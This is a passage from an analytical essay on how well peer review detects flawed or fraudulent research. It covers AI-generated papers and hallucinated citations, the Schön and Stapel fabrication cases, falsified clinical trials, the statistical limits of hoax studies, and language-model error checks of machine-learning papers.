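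When the makers checked for errors afterwards, they found that the system sometimes made what Sakana AI calls "embarrassing citation errors". For example, it credited the LSTM, a well-known type of neural network, to a 2016 work by Goodfellow instead of the 1997 paper by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber. Lu and colleagues also list more serious failings, including naive ideas, faulty implementations and a lack of rigour. They judged one of the three papers good enough for the workshop and none good enough for the main conference.

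The makers, who had every reason to look closely and could see the code, agreed with the reviewers' scores and thought one paper deserved a place at a lenient venue. A paper is not flawed merely because a program wrote it. Accepting a SCIgen paper is always a mistake because it has no content that could be right, but accepting this one may have been correct. If its reviewers missed a wrong citation, catching it would have led them to ask for a correction but probably not to change their scores.

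The reviewers also knew that the papers they were reading might be computer-generated, which may have made them more suspicious than usual. Nobody asked them to guess which ones were, so the experiment can't show whether they could tell.

Sakana AI mentions another group that sent partly AI-written manuscripts to a more lenient track of the same conference. The reviewers recommended rejection on average, but the organisers accepted the papers anyway because they wanted the track to be inclusive. These acceptances therefore do not show that the reviewers approved the papers.

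In 2025 the company Intology announced that its system Zochi had a paper accepted for the main programme of ACL, a leading conference on language processing. The paper described a way of getting language models to ignore their safety restrictions. The main programme is more selective than a workshop, but the acceptance again doesn't show that the reviewers missed a flaw.

A published physics paper to which an AI system had contributed an idea is a better example of a flaw that reviewers may have missed. *Theoretical Physics Slop* reports that the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim looked at it and "after a while realized the paper was nonsense". He expects more papers to pass review because they look technically correct. If he is right about this paper, a specialist needed some time to recognize it as nonsense, while anyone in the field could recognize a SCIgen paper as nonsense at once.

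### Invented references

Language models also introduce errors into papers that people wrote or edited themselves. References to works that do not exist are the easiest of these errors to count, because checking them requires no judgment about the science.

*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined 17,842 papers from three conferences on language processing. Software extracted about 740,000 references and looked up the titles of those that mentioned certain well-known sources. It found no close match for 4,104 references in 2,950 papers. The researchers checked these papers by hand and confirmed an invented reference in 295 of them. Most of the other 2,655 flagged papers were false alarms, often because the software had misread a title.

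In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) analysed 100 invented references that the company GPTZero had found in papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025. In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, Naddaf and Quill (2026) worked with another company to screen a wider sample of publications from five large publishers. They checked the 100 most suspicious by hand and confirmed 65.

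| Publications | Year | Number screened | With an invented reference | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP | 2024 | 7,236 | 20 | 0.3% |
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP | 2025 | 10,606 | 275 | 2.6% |
| NeurIPS | 2025 | 4,841 | 53 | 1.1% |
| Five publishers, all subjects | 2025 | about 4,000 | 65 | 1.6% |

The shares are minimums, and differences between the studies may reflect how thoroughly each group searched. The rise between the first two rows is more reliable because Sakai and colleagues used the same method for both years. At EMNLP 2025, the latest conference they studied, the share reached 3.7%. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found a similar trend in computing education, where the number of invented references in one conference's proceedings rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. If the rate in the last row held for the roughly seven million scholarly publications of 2025, more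 than 110,000 would contain an invalid reference.

Some of the NeurIPS examples were obviously fake. One reference named its first author as "Firstname Lastname", and another was by "John Smith and Jane Doe". Others were harder to spot. By Ansari's count, 27 of the 100 mixed real details with false ones, such as a wrong title with a group of authors who had published together that year. Four gave a working identifier that led to a different paper, so a reviewer who only tested whether the link worked would have found nothing wrong.

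Each NeurIPS paper had three to five reviewers, but they may not have seen all the false references, because authors submit a final version after acceptance and may have added some then. Screening submissions avoids this problem. Ansari notes that GPTZero found more than 50 invented references in papers under review for ICLR 2026, and that reviewers had given some of these papers 8 out of 10.

Reviewers missed these references, but the errors were usually small. Most of the affected language-processing papers had only one or two suspect references among about 40. Sakai and colleagues argue that only a reviewer who knows the cited work well would notice. An invented reference does not prove that a program wrote the paper, because authors may copy a faulty entry from a search engine or another article. Ansari traced one of the NeurIPS references to an earlier version of a different paper, whose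 authors had later corrected it.

A false reference does not always affect a paper's argument. In early 2026 Cabanac learned that a dental journal had cited a garbled version of his own preprint on tortured phrases, supposedly published in *Nature*. One author told Naddaf and Quill that a language model had suggested the reference and that it did not affect the conclusions. The journal corrected the reference.

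Much of this material never gets into print. Alison Johnston, an editor of the *Review of International Political Economy*, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. Joe Shockman, whose company Grounded AI screened the papers for Naddaf and Quill, says his software flags about ten times as many problem references in submissions as in published work. Publishers therefore seem to remove most of them, though some probably disappear only because journals reject the weak papers they are in. We can't tell from the ratio how many the referees noticed.

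### Manuscripts that editors stopped

Editors can also stop entire fake papers before a referee sees them. Benjamin Skuse, a journalist at *IEEE Spectrum*, tested this at the journal *IEEE Access* with the consent of its executive editor, Jenny Mahoney. The Taiwanese news report *記者用AI產出兩篇科學稿，IEEE期刊預檢發現引用問題* (林, 2026) summarised the test in October 2026.

Skuse used the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini to put together his first manuscript, which described a study of light pulses that nobody had carried out. One checking tool flagged 12 invented references and another could not verify 24. Gaetano Assanto, a physicist who works on the subject, thought the manuscript looked professional but doubted some of its physical claims.

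For the second manuscript, Skuse used FARS, a system that runs computational experiments and writes up the results. He deleted the statement that an automated system had produced the work and put his own name on the manuscript. This time it had no invented references, but Mahoney said the journal would reject it because it relied heavily on preprints. She also noticed meaningless labels in the figures that the software had not flagged.

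Neither manuscript reached peer review, so the test provides no evidence about referees. Mahoney also knew what she was looking at, and may have examined the figures more closely than a busy editor would.

In *The New Age of Academic Fraud* (September 2026), the economic historian Mark Koyama recounts that he was about to send a paper on the Ottoman constitutional elections of 1918 to referees for *Explorations in Economic History* when he began to wonder whether there had been any Ottoman elections that year. The paper had a sensible question and a plausible statistical method, but no such elections took place.

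Koyama examined the manuscript with the language model Claude, which found that every regression controlled for distance to Petrograd and Moscow, although the paper was about the Ottoman Empire. With Claude's help, he traced it to a genuine 2025 article on industrialisation and support for the radical left in Russia's 1917 election. The faker had changed the setting and reworded the text, which might have got it past a plagiarism checker, but had copied the statistical results unchanged. Nearly all the references were to real papers on unrelated subjects.

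The specialists Koyama had in mind as referees would surely have known that the election never took place. They would have had much less evidence of the fraud if the faker had chosen a real election and invented new numbers. An editor similarly writes in Times Higher Education's *AI-based fake papers are a new threat to academic publishing* that other fake submissions were easy to catch because each copied a single paper, and that one pieced together from many sources would be far harder to detect.

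## Fabricated data in the Schön and Stapel frauds

The physicist Jan Hendrik Schön and the social psychologist Diederik Stapel both published invented results in leading journals for years before colleagues exposed them. The inquiries that followed obtained drafts, data files and testimony that no referee had seen. Referees in both cases had overlooked warning signs in the manuscripts, but most of the proof came from comparing papers or inspecting files, which referees had no reason to do if they assumed the authors were honest.

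### Schön's claims about organic electronics

Schön worked at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telecommunications company Lucent. He and his co-authors reported that organic crystals, which normally conduct electricity poorly, could act as superconductors and lasers, and that a single molecule could work as a transistor. They also claimed to have made carbon-60, a ball-shaped molecule, superconduct at higher temperatures than before, according to Physics Today's *Bell Labs convenes committee to investigate questions of scientific misconduct*.

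Many of the experiments relied on the field effect. A voltage across a thin insulating film draws electric charge to the surface of a crystal, which changes how well the surface conducts without changing the crystal's chemistry. Schön's results required films that could withstand extremely strong fields, and he made them on a machine at his old university in Konstanz, Germany. According to Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* (2002), researchers thought they needed fields of up to 80 million volts per centimetre, but those trying to reproduce the work reached only about 15 million. Their failures were weak evidence of fraud, because a genuine but difficult technique would also have been hard to reproduce.

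In spring 2002, physicists inside and outside Bell Labs pointed out that figures in different papers looked suspiciously alike. *Bell Labs physicist fired for misconduct* (Durrani, 2002) reports that the first similarities were between graphs in two papers in *Science* and one in *Nature*. According to Salon (2002), Schön called the duplicates a clerical error and offered substitutes.

Bell Labs appointed a committee of five, led by Malcolm Beasley of Stanford University, after receiving complaints about 25 papers with 20 co-authors. Beasley, Datta and colleagues (2002), in *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct*, examined 24 allegations and found misconduct in 16. They found six others troubling but were not convinced they were misconduct, and two had no clear connection with a publication. Bell Labs fired Schön and wrote to the eight journals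 that had published the affected papers. EBSCO counts eight retractions by *Science* and six by the *Physical Review* journals.

### Why identical noise is decisive

A measured curve combines the effect under study with noise, the small random errors from the equipment and the sample. Two successful experiments on similar devices should produce curves with similar shapes, but the small bumps caused by noise should differ. If the bumps match, the curves almost certainly come from the same set of numbers.

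If two curves each have 50 points and their noise is independent, the chance that every pair of corresponding points falls on the same side of the smooth trend is 1 in 2⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion. Real noise can drift, pushing neighbouring points in the same direction and making a match more likely. But a match in the size of every deviation as well as its direction would be much less likely.

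MRS Bulletin's *Independent Committee Finds Scientific Misconduct in Investigation of Bell Labs Researcher* (2002) describes two figures in one of Schön's papers that showed the same noise for two different molecules, on scales that differed by a factor of two. Another paper, which reported superconductivity in the plastic polythiophene, included a graph of electrical resistance against temperature at four densities of surface charge. When the committee divided the values on one curve by 3.96, they matched those on another at all but one point.

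Identical noise proves that at least one curve is not what its caption describes, but it doesn't prove intent, because a scientist who accidentally put the wrong file into a figure would produce the same match. Schön's explanation could account for a single duplicated figure, but it is much less plausible for a curve whose values somebody had multiplied by 3.96. The committee also found parts of curves reused to represent different materials. Schön could not explain how the polythiophene data had arisen. In another paper, he had replaced measurements with values from a formula. He told the committee, "I felt that a smoother curve would look much better."

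### What Schön's referees could see

The committee never saw Schön's raw data. He had deleted the files, saying his computer didn't have enough memory, and his experimental devices were broken or discarded. Early electronic drafts of his papers still contained the processed numbers behind some graphs, so the committee could compare curves exactly, while referees normally had only the finished figures.

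| Warning sign | What a person needed to find it |
|---|---|
| Same noise in two figures of one paper | The manuscript, and a reason to compare the figures closely |
| Polythiophene curves that differ by a factor of 3.96 | The manuscript to suspect it, the numbers behind the graph to establish it |
| Superconducting transition in carbon-60 too sharp for so thin a layer | The manuscript and specialist knowledge |
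| Same curves for different devices in different papers | Both papers |
| Formula used in place of measurements | Schön's admission |
| No witness to the most important results | Inside knowledge |

A referee could have recognised a reused curve only by remembering the noise in an earlier figure about something else, and the referee of the first paper to use the curve had nothing to compare it with. Paul McEuen of Cornell University, who helped to raise the alarm, found substituted curves, but he told Physics Today that he knew nothing of the fabricated data until the committee reported.

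Donald Levy, editor of the *Journal of Chemical Physics*, said referees should not have been expected to catch the fraud, because they "need to assume that the authors are operating in good faith". In his view, screening every paper for fraud would seriously hinder science. Marc Brodsky, head of the American Institute of Physics, said a referee's main tasks are to check that a paper reports physically reasonable phenomena and gives enough detail for others to question it.

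Brodsky's standard is stricter than it sounds, because contradictions with known physics were one of the three kinds of allegation the committee examined. A referee could have questioned the sharp transition in carbon-60, although the figure crowded 20 similar curves together and the committee enlarged one to examine it. But a question might not have stopped the paper, since Schön responded to the first complaints with new figures, and a referee who trusted him might well have accepted one.

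People with much better access than the referees also missed the fraud. Bertram Batlogg, Schön's senior co-author, had asked him for additional data and experimental details. Christian Kloc, who grew the crystals, had watched Schön make measurements. Bell Labs managers heard of problems in autumn 2001 and attributed them to sloppiness and poor record-keeping. The committee cleared all the co-authors of misconduct, though it questioned whether Batlogg should have insisted on more checks for such extraordinary results.

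### Stapel's invented data files

Stapel was a dean at Tilburg University in the Netherlands and had earlier worked in Amsterdam and Groningen. Each of the three universities appointed a committee, and the Levelt, Noort and Drenth Committees published a joint report, *Falende wetenschap* (2012). Most fraud inquiries examine only suspect papers or a small sample, but these committees set out to examine everything Stapel had published. They examined 137 publications and found 55 to be fraudulent and another ten to show serious evidence of fraud, according to Levelt (2013), who led the investigation. Ten doctoral dissertations he supervised were also at least partly fraudulent. The earliest fraud the committees could confirm dates from 2004, according to Univers' *Levelt* (2012).

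Times Higher Education's *Black hole at heart of star's collapse* describes Stapel's usual method. He would claim to run a study and process the results, either alone or with an assistant nobody knew. He then gave a collaborator a file of data, often entirely invented, that was ready for analysis. The collaborator ran statistical tests on it in good faith.

Working at two universities helped Stapel hide the fabrication. He told doctoral students in Tilburg that he could have a study run in Groningen, and told students in Groningen the reverse. He also claimed to have collected data in schools, though by his own account many of those studies never took place. The committees found no co-author complicit. Collaborators mostly regarded his handling of the data as a favour, and those who called his results "too good to be true" meant it as praise. When one student kept asking for the raw data,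 Stapel accused the student of doubting his abilities as a renowned professor.

Three young researchers in Stapel's department exposed him after watching him for months. Medical Xpress' *Dutch psychologist apologizes for research fraud* (2012) reports that statistical tests showed that data he had supplied were too perfect. In August 2011 the three took their suspicions to the head of the department, who informed the university's rector. Three other young researchers had reported irregularities to faculty managers earlier, and two professors had noticed data that looked too good, but no action followed.

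The whistleblowers had much to lose because their careers depended on the department. Unlike referees, they had the data files and could watch how Stapel worked.

### Statistics that reviewers passed

Stapel's published papers contained more clues than Schön's. The Levelt, Noort and Drenth Committees explain that he used a simple method to fill in his data and get the result he wanted. People who invent numbers tend to make effects too large and include too little random variation.

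One clue to Stapel's fabrication was the share of variance explained, meaning how much of the difference between people's scores comes from the experimental condition. Master's students working with a committee statistician calculated it for recent papers in two major social psychology journals. The average was 22%, and four-fifths of the values were below 35%. Some of Stapel's papers reported 85% or 95%.

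In one article, repeated versions of the same experimental condition had identical averages to four decimal places. Another reported 24 tests that all found no difference between two groups, each with an F statistic below 1. F compares the difference between groups with the variation inside them. When two groups truly do not differ, F falls below 1 about 68% of the time, so 24 such results in a row would occur roughly once in 10,000 series of independent tests. Using the details in the article, the committees considered the probability "impossibly" small.

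Some clues required a short calculation. On a scale from 1 to 7, for example, an average of 4 with a standard deviation of 3 is possible only if half the participants chose 1 and the other half chose 7. The committees inferred from one paper's summary figures that every score was either the lowest or the highest on the scale, which almost never happens with real people.

Other evidence was only in the data files. Stapel had copied participants' scores from one experiment to another, and the committees found the copies when they sorted the rows by score instead of by participant number. They also found it suspicious that no answers were missing, since people who fill in questionnaires by hand nearly always skip something.

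For 49 older publications, neither data nor research materials survived, so the committees judged them mainly from the published text. They could report signs of fraud but not prove it, and the ten papers with serious evidence apparently belong to this group. They established fraud in 55 of the other 88 publications. Stapel may have cheated less early in his career, and he denied cheating in Amsterdam, so the missing data may not explain the whole difference. But even statisticians looking for fraud could not determine from the published text alone whether the older papers were fraudulent.

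### The criticism of reviewers and the replies

The committees blamed the whole field as well as Stapel. BioEdge quotes their complaint that colleagues at home and abroad had noticed "virtually nothing of all the impossibilities, peculiarities and sloppiness". The committees also criticised editors and reviewers at leading international journals for often preferring an interesting story to a rigorous one. The University of Groningen's *Stapel fraud case a catalyst for integrity discussion* (2012) summarises their conclusion that science around Stapel had failed on a major scale, which had delayed his exposure.

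The committees described "verification bias", a habit of designing and reporting research so that it confirms the researcher's hypothesis. According to Error Statistics' *some statistical dirty laundry* (2013), interviewees defended violations of proper method by saying "that is what I have learned in practice". Stapel also repeated real experiments with small changes when he did not get the results he wanted. The committees did not count leaving out unwelcome results as fraud, but in a field that tolerates this practice, many results will look too clean, and invented ones may then surprise reviewers less.

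A social psychologist replied in Univers' *The Levelt critique of social psychology is “sloppy science”* that the committees suffered from hindsight bias, because they knew most of the work was fraudulent before they read it. The reviewers, by contrast, were judging papers by a star with an unblemished reputation. They also saw one paper at a time, and fraud is rare. The critic added that nobody had called Schön's referees sloppy.

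Much of this is fair. A referee who suspected fraud whenever an effect explained more than 35% of the variance would have suspected about one ordinary paper in five. But effects that explain 85% or 95% of the variance are so rare that questioning them would have affected few honest authors. A referee could also question averages that matched to four decimal places without accusing anyone of fraud, since a copying mistake could produce them.

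Reputation is a weaker excuse. In the trial by Okike and colleagues, famous names made reviewers more willing to accept a paper but had no detectable effect on how many errors they found. Stapel's reviewers probably missed the problems in his statistics because few reviewers recalculate anything, whoever the author is. So the committees were right that reviewers could have caught some of his papers. But the committees had statisticians, more than a year and most of the later data. A reviewer who questioned a strange average would have had to rely on Stapel's explanation, unlike an overseer with the power to demand the evidence.

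### Trials with and without patient data

*False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) reports a larger comparison. As an editor, Carlisle checked all 526 randomised trials submitted to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020. For 153 of them, he examined a spreadsheet of every patient's measurements. For the other 373, he had only the manuscript and public information, such as trial registrations and earlier papers. The table also counts the trials he considered fatally flawed, which he called "zombies".

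| Trials | Number | False data | Zombies |
|---|---|---|---|
| With patient data | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| Without patient data | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |
| All trials before March 2019 | 314 | 12 (4%) | 8 (3%) |
| All trials after March 2019 | 212 | 61 (29%) | 35 (17%) |

The first two rows overstate what the spreadsheets revealed, because Carlisle at first requested patient data only when something looked wrong. From March 2019 the journal requested it routinely from authors in seven countries that submitted many trials, including China, Egypt and India. Ioannidis (2020) calls the 153 trials a biased sample in an accompanying editorial, *Hundreds of thousands of zombie randomised trials circulate among us*.

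The last two rows largely avoid this problem because they include every trial submitted in each period. The share of trials for which Carlisle had patient data rose from 5% to 65%, and the share in which he found false data rose from 4% to 29%. More of the later trials came from China, but the share with false data also rose among Chinese trials alone, from 4 of 47 to 23 of 49. Carlisle may also have become better at finding false data, but he could hardly have improved that much in so short a time.

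Carlisle also ran a statistical check on the same trials. He calculated how likely random allocation was to produce groups with the average age, weight and other characteristics reported in each manuscript, and treated a probability below 1% as a warning. Of the 73 trials in which he found false data, 61 would have passed this test.

A typical paper reports averages for about five such characteristics, while the median spreadsheet had 4,559 cells, so someone who invents data has to make far more numbers look natural in a spreadsheet than in a paper. Carlisle coloured the cells by value, sorted the rows and looked for repeated sequences.

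He did catch a few zombies from the manuscript alone. One reported 32 proportions, such as 26 of 100 patients without nausea, and the number of patients was even in all 32. If odd and even counts are equally likely, the chance of this is about one in four billion. In another, 21 of the 23 p-values were calculated incorrectly.

Other evidence suggests that systematic reading can find more than Carlisle's 2%. *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* reports that Alfirevic and colleagues applied a trustworthiness checklist to 374 trials in Cochrane reviews and concluded that 95 (25%) deserved exclusion. Untrustworthy reporting does not prove that the data are false, so the two percentages measure different things.

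Carlisle counted impossible values and wrong calculations as false data. Honest authors can produce these, so "false" in his study does not always mean "fraudulent". *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* argues that only an investigation can determine why published data are wrong. Carlisle was also the sole judge, as Ioannidis notes, and he knew each trial's country and authors. He admits that he was less inclined to trust authors who had submitted a zombie before. Ioannidis still thinks most of the anomalies are very unlikely to be due to chance.

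In *Risk of bias and problematic trials* (2024), a later study of submissions to the same journal, Bramley also found that problematic trials often could not be identified without patient data. These trials all came from single centres and tended to have fewer authors, but he could not otherwise reliably tell them from the rest.

### Fakes that survive a look at the data

A data file helps only if someone examines it closely. Most of Stapel's co-authors had his files and suspected nothing. Carlisle missed some zombie trials when he first looked at their spreadsheets. In one case he noticed repeated sequences of numbers only at the paper's fourth revision, and the authors then said that a medical student had made the data up. He had edited another trial through five revisions before *Anaesthesia* published it in March 2019, and the journal asked for the patient data only that month. He saw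 the copied blocks in the spreadsheet only after sorting its 536 rows by age, height and weight.

He spent more than 24 hours on that spreadsheet. Ioannidis puts the average at about three hours per trial and doubts that less experienced editors would be as quick. Few volunteer referees could add that much work to an ordinary review. At least 24 of the rejected trials with false data later appeared in journals, including three in *Anaesthesia*, two of them after the authors had corrected what Carlisle thought were honest mistakes.

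The frauds that inquiries uncover are probably the clumsier ones. The Levelt, Noort and Drenth Committees point out that Stapel could have avoided many of the oddities in his data by using more advanced statistical methods to invent it. Ioannidis thinks the same of the zombie trials, many of which contained copied blocks of spreadsheet cells. Someone who simulated patients with realistic variation and a few missing values could pass Carlisle's checks. To catch this, an editor would have to confirm with the hospital that the patients existed.

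## What a successful hoax shows about reviewer reliability

A hoax usually becomes public when a journal accepts it, so people who know only the public cases will overestimate how often hoaxes get past reviewers. They will underestimate how often frauds do, because a fraud usually becomes public when someone detects it. Even a complete list of hoaxes would not give a detection rate, because a journal's decision depends on much more than whether its reviewers noticed the paper's flaws.

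### Failed attempts

Suppose every journal in a field has a 10% chance of accepting a certain hoax paper. A hoaxer who tries one journal will probably fail, but one who tries 20 has an 88% chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.9²⁰). The press then reports, correctly, that a journal has accepted nonsense, but readers can't tell how many others rejected it.

Successful hoaxes can dominate the public record without anyone hiding the failures. If 20 people each try one journal and about 18 are rejected, those 18 have no successful hoax to report. *Sokal Squared Grievance Studies Hoax* (2018), an essay on the history of such projects, describes several hoaxes besides Sokal's. In one, the *Journal of Badiou Studies* published an article that the two philosophers who wrote it considered nonsensical. In another, *Totalitarianism and Democracy* published a study claiming that the patrol dogs at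 the Berlin Wall were descended from concentration-camp dogs. Both hoaxes succeeded, and a history that relies on public cases is unlikely to include many that failed.

Hoaxers can avoid this problem by reporting every attempt, as Bohannon did. The three critics of gender studies at first reported only what happened to their 20 papers, not the results of their 48 submissions to 29 journals.

### Chosen journals and topics

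Hoaxers also choose their targets. In Areo's *Academic Grievance Studies and the Corruption of Scholarship* (2018), the trio explain that they wrote for fields they had come to see as "particularly susceptible". They rewrote one failed paper for *Qualitative Inquiry* because they thought it might have a chance there, but the journal rejected it without review. Choosing targets is a sensible way to show that a hoax can succeed, but it makes the success rate a poor guide to journals the hoaxers avoided.

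The results also differed between fields. *Sokal Squared Grievance Studies Hoax* quotes a count by the sociologist Gabriel Rossman, in which sociology journals rejected all six papers they received. Journals in gender and cultural studies accepted or requested revisions to 11 of 15. If both groups had been equally likely to respond favourably, the sociology journals would have rejected all six only about 0.4% of the time.

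The results don't show that sociologists review more carefully, because a hoax's success also depends on the hoaxer's skill. The essay points out that the trio knew gender studies better and that sociology journals strongly favour quantitative work, so the papers may have been worse imitations of sociology.

### Small numbers

Journals accepted seven of the trio's 20 papers, or 35%, but with slightly different luck the number could have been five or ten. The 95% confidence interval, the range of underlying acceptance rates that fit the result reasonably well, runs from about 18% to 57%. Seven acceptances is about two standard deviations above the 3.6 expected at a rate of 18%, and about two below the 11.4 expected at 57%.

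| Count | Acceptance rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 13 papers accepted or retired | 54% | 29% to 77% |
| 7 of 20 papers written | 35% | 18% to 57% |
| 7 of 48 submissions | 15% | 7% to 27% |
| Bohannon's 157 of 255 decisions | 62% | 55% to 67% |

The intervals in the first and third rows come from the same seven acceptances but do not overlap, because the first row gives a paper's chance of eventually being accepted and the third gives its chance at each attempt. The intervals for the trio's papers are too narrow, because the calculation treats the attempts as independent even though the same three people wrote all the papers and learned from each round of reviews.

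Bohannon's much larger sample gives a narrower interval. But many of his journals apparently did not review the paper, so more submissions would not have made his figure a better estimate of how well reviewers read.

### The missing sincere papers

A journal may accept a hoax because its reviewers missed the flaws or because it accepts most of what it receives. To tell these apart, a researcher needs to know how often the journal accepts sincere papers of similar length, style and subject.

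Let *s* be the acceptance rate for sincere papers and *h* the rate for hoaxes. Suppose that journals reject every hoax whose flaws the reviewers notice and accept the rest at rate *s*. If reviewers notice the flaws with probability *d*, then *h* = *s*(1 − *d*), so *d* = 1 − *h*/*s*. The rates in the table are invented.

| Sincere papers accepted | Hoaxes accepted | Implied detection rate |
|---|---|---|
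| 70% | 35% | 50% |
| 50% | 35% | 30% |
| 35% | 35% | 0% |
| 10% | 10% | 0% |

A 35% acceptance rate for hoaxes is thus compatible with reviewers catching half of them or none. The last row describes a selective journal. According to *Does Peer Review Identify the Best Papers?*, the political science journals *American Journal of Political Science* and *International Studies Quarterly* accepted 9.6% and 8.9% of submissions in 2014. Journals like these could reject nine hoaxes in ten even if their reviewers noticed nothing wrong with them.

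*Sokal Squared Grievance Studies Hoax* gives the journals too much credit. It counts 37 of the trio's 48 submissions as rebuffed and concludes that the process filtered out junk more than three-quarters of the time. But a journal that rejected three-quarters of its submissions at random would also reject about three-quarters of the junk. The essay notes that most earlier studies of this kind in the social sciences, which it traces back to at least 1975, had a control group. It predicts that sincere control papers would have done better than the trio's hoaxes, which is plausible but untested.

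The formula is only approximate for real journals. Editors accepted 16 of Bohannon's papers after reviewers had named a scientific flaw, and in such cases the formula underestimates the detection rate. The estimate is too high if journals reject hoaxes for other reasons, such as clumsy writing.

### How far one acceptance should change an opinion

Suppose a journal's reviewers are either careful, and notice a hoax's fatal flaw 80% of the time, or lax, and notice it 20% of the time. The journal rejects the paper if they notice the flaw and otherwise accepts it half the time. It will then accept the hoax 10% of the time (0.2 × 0.5) if its reviewers are careful and 40% of the time (0.8 × 0.5) if they are lax. By Bayes' theorem, a single acceptance therefore multiplies the odds that the reviewers are lax by four.

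The likelihood ratio is the probability of acceptance if the reviewers are lax divided by its probability if they are careful, here 40% / 10% = 4. Suppose somebody believed beforehand that one journal in five had lax reviewers, which is odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying these odds by 4 gives 1 to 1. The acceptance therefore raises the probability that this journal's reviewers are lax from 20% to 50%, which is a large change, but they are still as likely to be careful as lax.

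The update is much smaller for a whole field. Suppose all the journals in a field have careful reviewers or all have lax ones, again with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of careful reviewers. A hoaxer submits to 20 of them and announces only that one accepted. At least one acceptance is 88% likely if the reviewers are careful and practically certain if they are lax. The likelihood ratio is only 1.14, so the probability that the field's reviewers are lax rises from 20% to 22%.

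A rejection can be even less informative. A journal that accepts only 10% of the papers in which reviewers notice no flaw would reject the hoax 98% of the time with careful reviewers and 92% of the time with lax ones, so a rejection should hardly change anyone's opinion of the reviewers.

A full record of attempts is better evidence, but what it shows about reviewers depends on how often the journals accept papers in general. If journals accept half of the papers in which reviewers notice no flaw, seven acceptances in 48 submissions are about 1,000 times as probable with careful reviewers as with lax ones. If journals accept only a fifth of such papers, the same record is about 70 times as probable with lax reviewers as with careful ones. Many of the 48 were resubmissions of the same papers, so these ratios are only illustrative. Still, the reversal shows how much the conclusion depends on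 the journals' acceptance rate for sincere papers, which the record doesn't include.

### Why nonsense is rare in print

People can also overestimate how reliable reviewers are. *Prevalence of nonsensical algorithmically generated papers in the scientific literature* estimates that SCIgen produced 75 of every million published computing papers. The rate could be this low because reviewers catch nearly all such nonsense or because hardly anybody submits it.

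Suppose authors submit two million sincere papers, and conferences and journals accept half of all papers in which reviewers notice no nonsense. They would then publish about a million sincere papers, along with some generated by SCIgen.

| SCIgen papers submitted | Share that reviewers catch | SCIgen papers published |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0% | 75 |
| 1,500 | 90% | 75 |
| 15,000 | 99% | 75 |

In the first row, reviewers catch nothing and the published rate is still 75 per million. Readers need the number of submissions as well as the published rate to tell these cases apart.

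Estimates of the overall share of fake submissions don't show how often reviewers catch SCIgen papers. According to *Fake papers abound in the literature* (2025), publishers think that about 2% of the papers submitted to most journals are probably fake, and that the share can be much higher at some journals. If 2% of submissions were SCIgen papers, a published rate of 75 per million would imply that reviewers caught more than 99% of them. But the 2% covers fakes of every kind, including competent-looking papers with invented data, and SCIgen papers may be a tiny part of it.

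### Mistakes in published AI papers

Ordinary mistakes are far more common than hoaxes. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used GPT-5 to look for them in a random sample of 2,500 published papers from the machine-learning conferences ICLR and NeurIPS and the journal TMLR. They counted only mistakes with a clear right answer, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and contradictions between a table and the text. One model listed possible mistakes. A second rechecked the list and marked mistakes as potentially substantive if they could change some of the results, alter their interpretation or seriously confuse a reader.

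The system reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of the papers. Just over half of the mistakes were in the mathematics. Most were minor, but 24% of the ICLR papers, 31% of the NeurIPS papers and 36% of the TMLR papers had at least one potentially substantive mistake.

A count of reported errors is of little use unless people check them. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) asked three other language models whether published articles contained "clear errors". All three answered yes for most articles, and one for almost all. The share of yes answers depended much more on the model than on the journal, which suggests that the answers reflected the models' habits more than the articles' quality.

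Bianchi and colleagues checked the system's reports in 60 papers, chosen at random from those with a potentially substantive mistake. They examined all 316 mistakes the system had reported in these papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. Some of the false alarms came from misreading the file. In one case, the software that converted the page to text dropped a square root, and the system then reported the formula as wrong.

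To estimate how many mistakes the system missed, they planted 90 errors in copies of five papers that members of the group had co-written. The system found 60% of them. If both rates held for all 2,500 papers, the average paper would contain 4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60, or about 6.5, real mistakes. The estimate is rough because real mistakes may be harder or easier to find than planted ones. The group also did the checking themselves and checked no papers in which the system had reported only minor mistakes, so its precision may be different for those papers.

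Each of these mistakes either got past the reviewers or entered the paper after review. Bianchi and colleagues did not examine the submitted versions, so their count, like the SCIgen count, doesn't give a detection rate. The published average of 6.5 mistakes is consistent with submissions that averaged 6.5 and reviewers who caught none, or with submissions that averaged 9.3 and reviewers who caught 30%.

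Reviewers may not have been required to read every page. In a 2020 ICLR paper, one invalid step in an appendix undermined three of the four main theoretical results. At ICML 2026, another machine-learning conference, the organisers expected reviewers to read the main text but not necessarily the appendices, according to Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*.

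The system found an average of 3.8 mistakes per NeurIPS paper in 2021 and 5.9 in 2025. Longer appendices can't explain the whole rise, because the average also increased when the system read only the first ten pages. Authors may have become more hurried, reviewers less thorough, or both.

For a reader of published work, these mistakes matter much more than nonsense papers. About 27% of the 2,500 papers had a potentially substantive mistake, more than 3,000 times the estimated share of SCIgen papers in computing. Even if half of the reported mistakes weren't real, the share would still be well over 1,000 times as large.

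### How the designs compare

| Design | What it estimates | Known biases | Agreement with other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial with planted errors | Detection rate for the chosen errors | Errors may not resemble real ones; reviewers may stop listing them early | Three medical trials agree on 25% to 34%; rates for subtle errors are much lower |
| Single hoax | Whether one journal could accept such a paper, and how that happened | Failures stay unknown; the hoaxer picks the target | Sokal's editors excused faults they had noticed, as some of Bohannon's editors did |
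| Counted hoax | Acceptance rate at the chosen journals | No matching sincere papers | Rates run from 15% to 62%, partly because targets and ways of counting differ |
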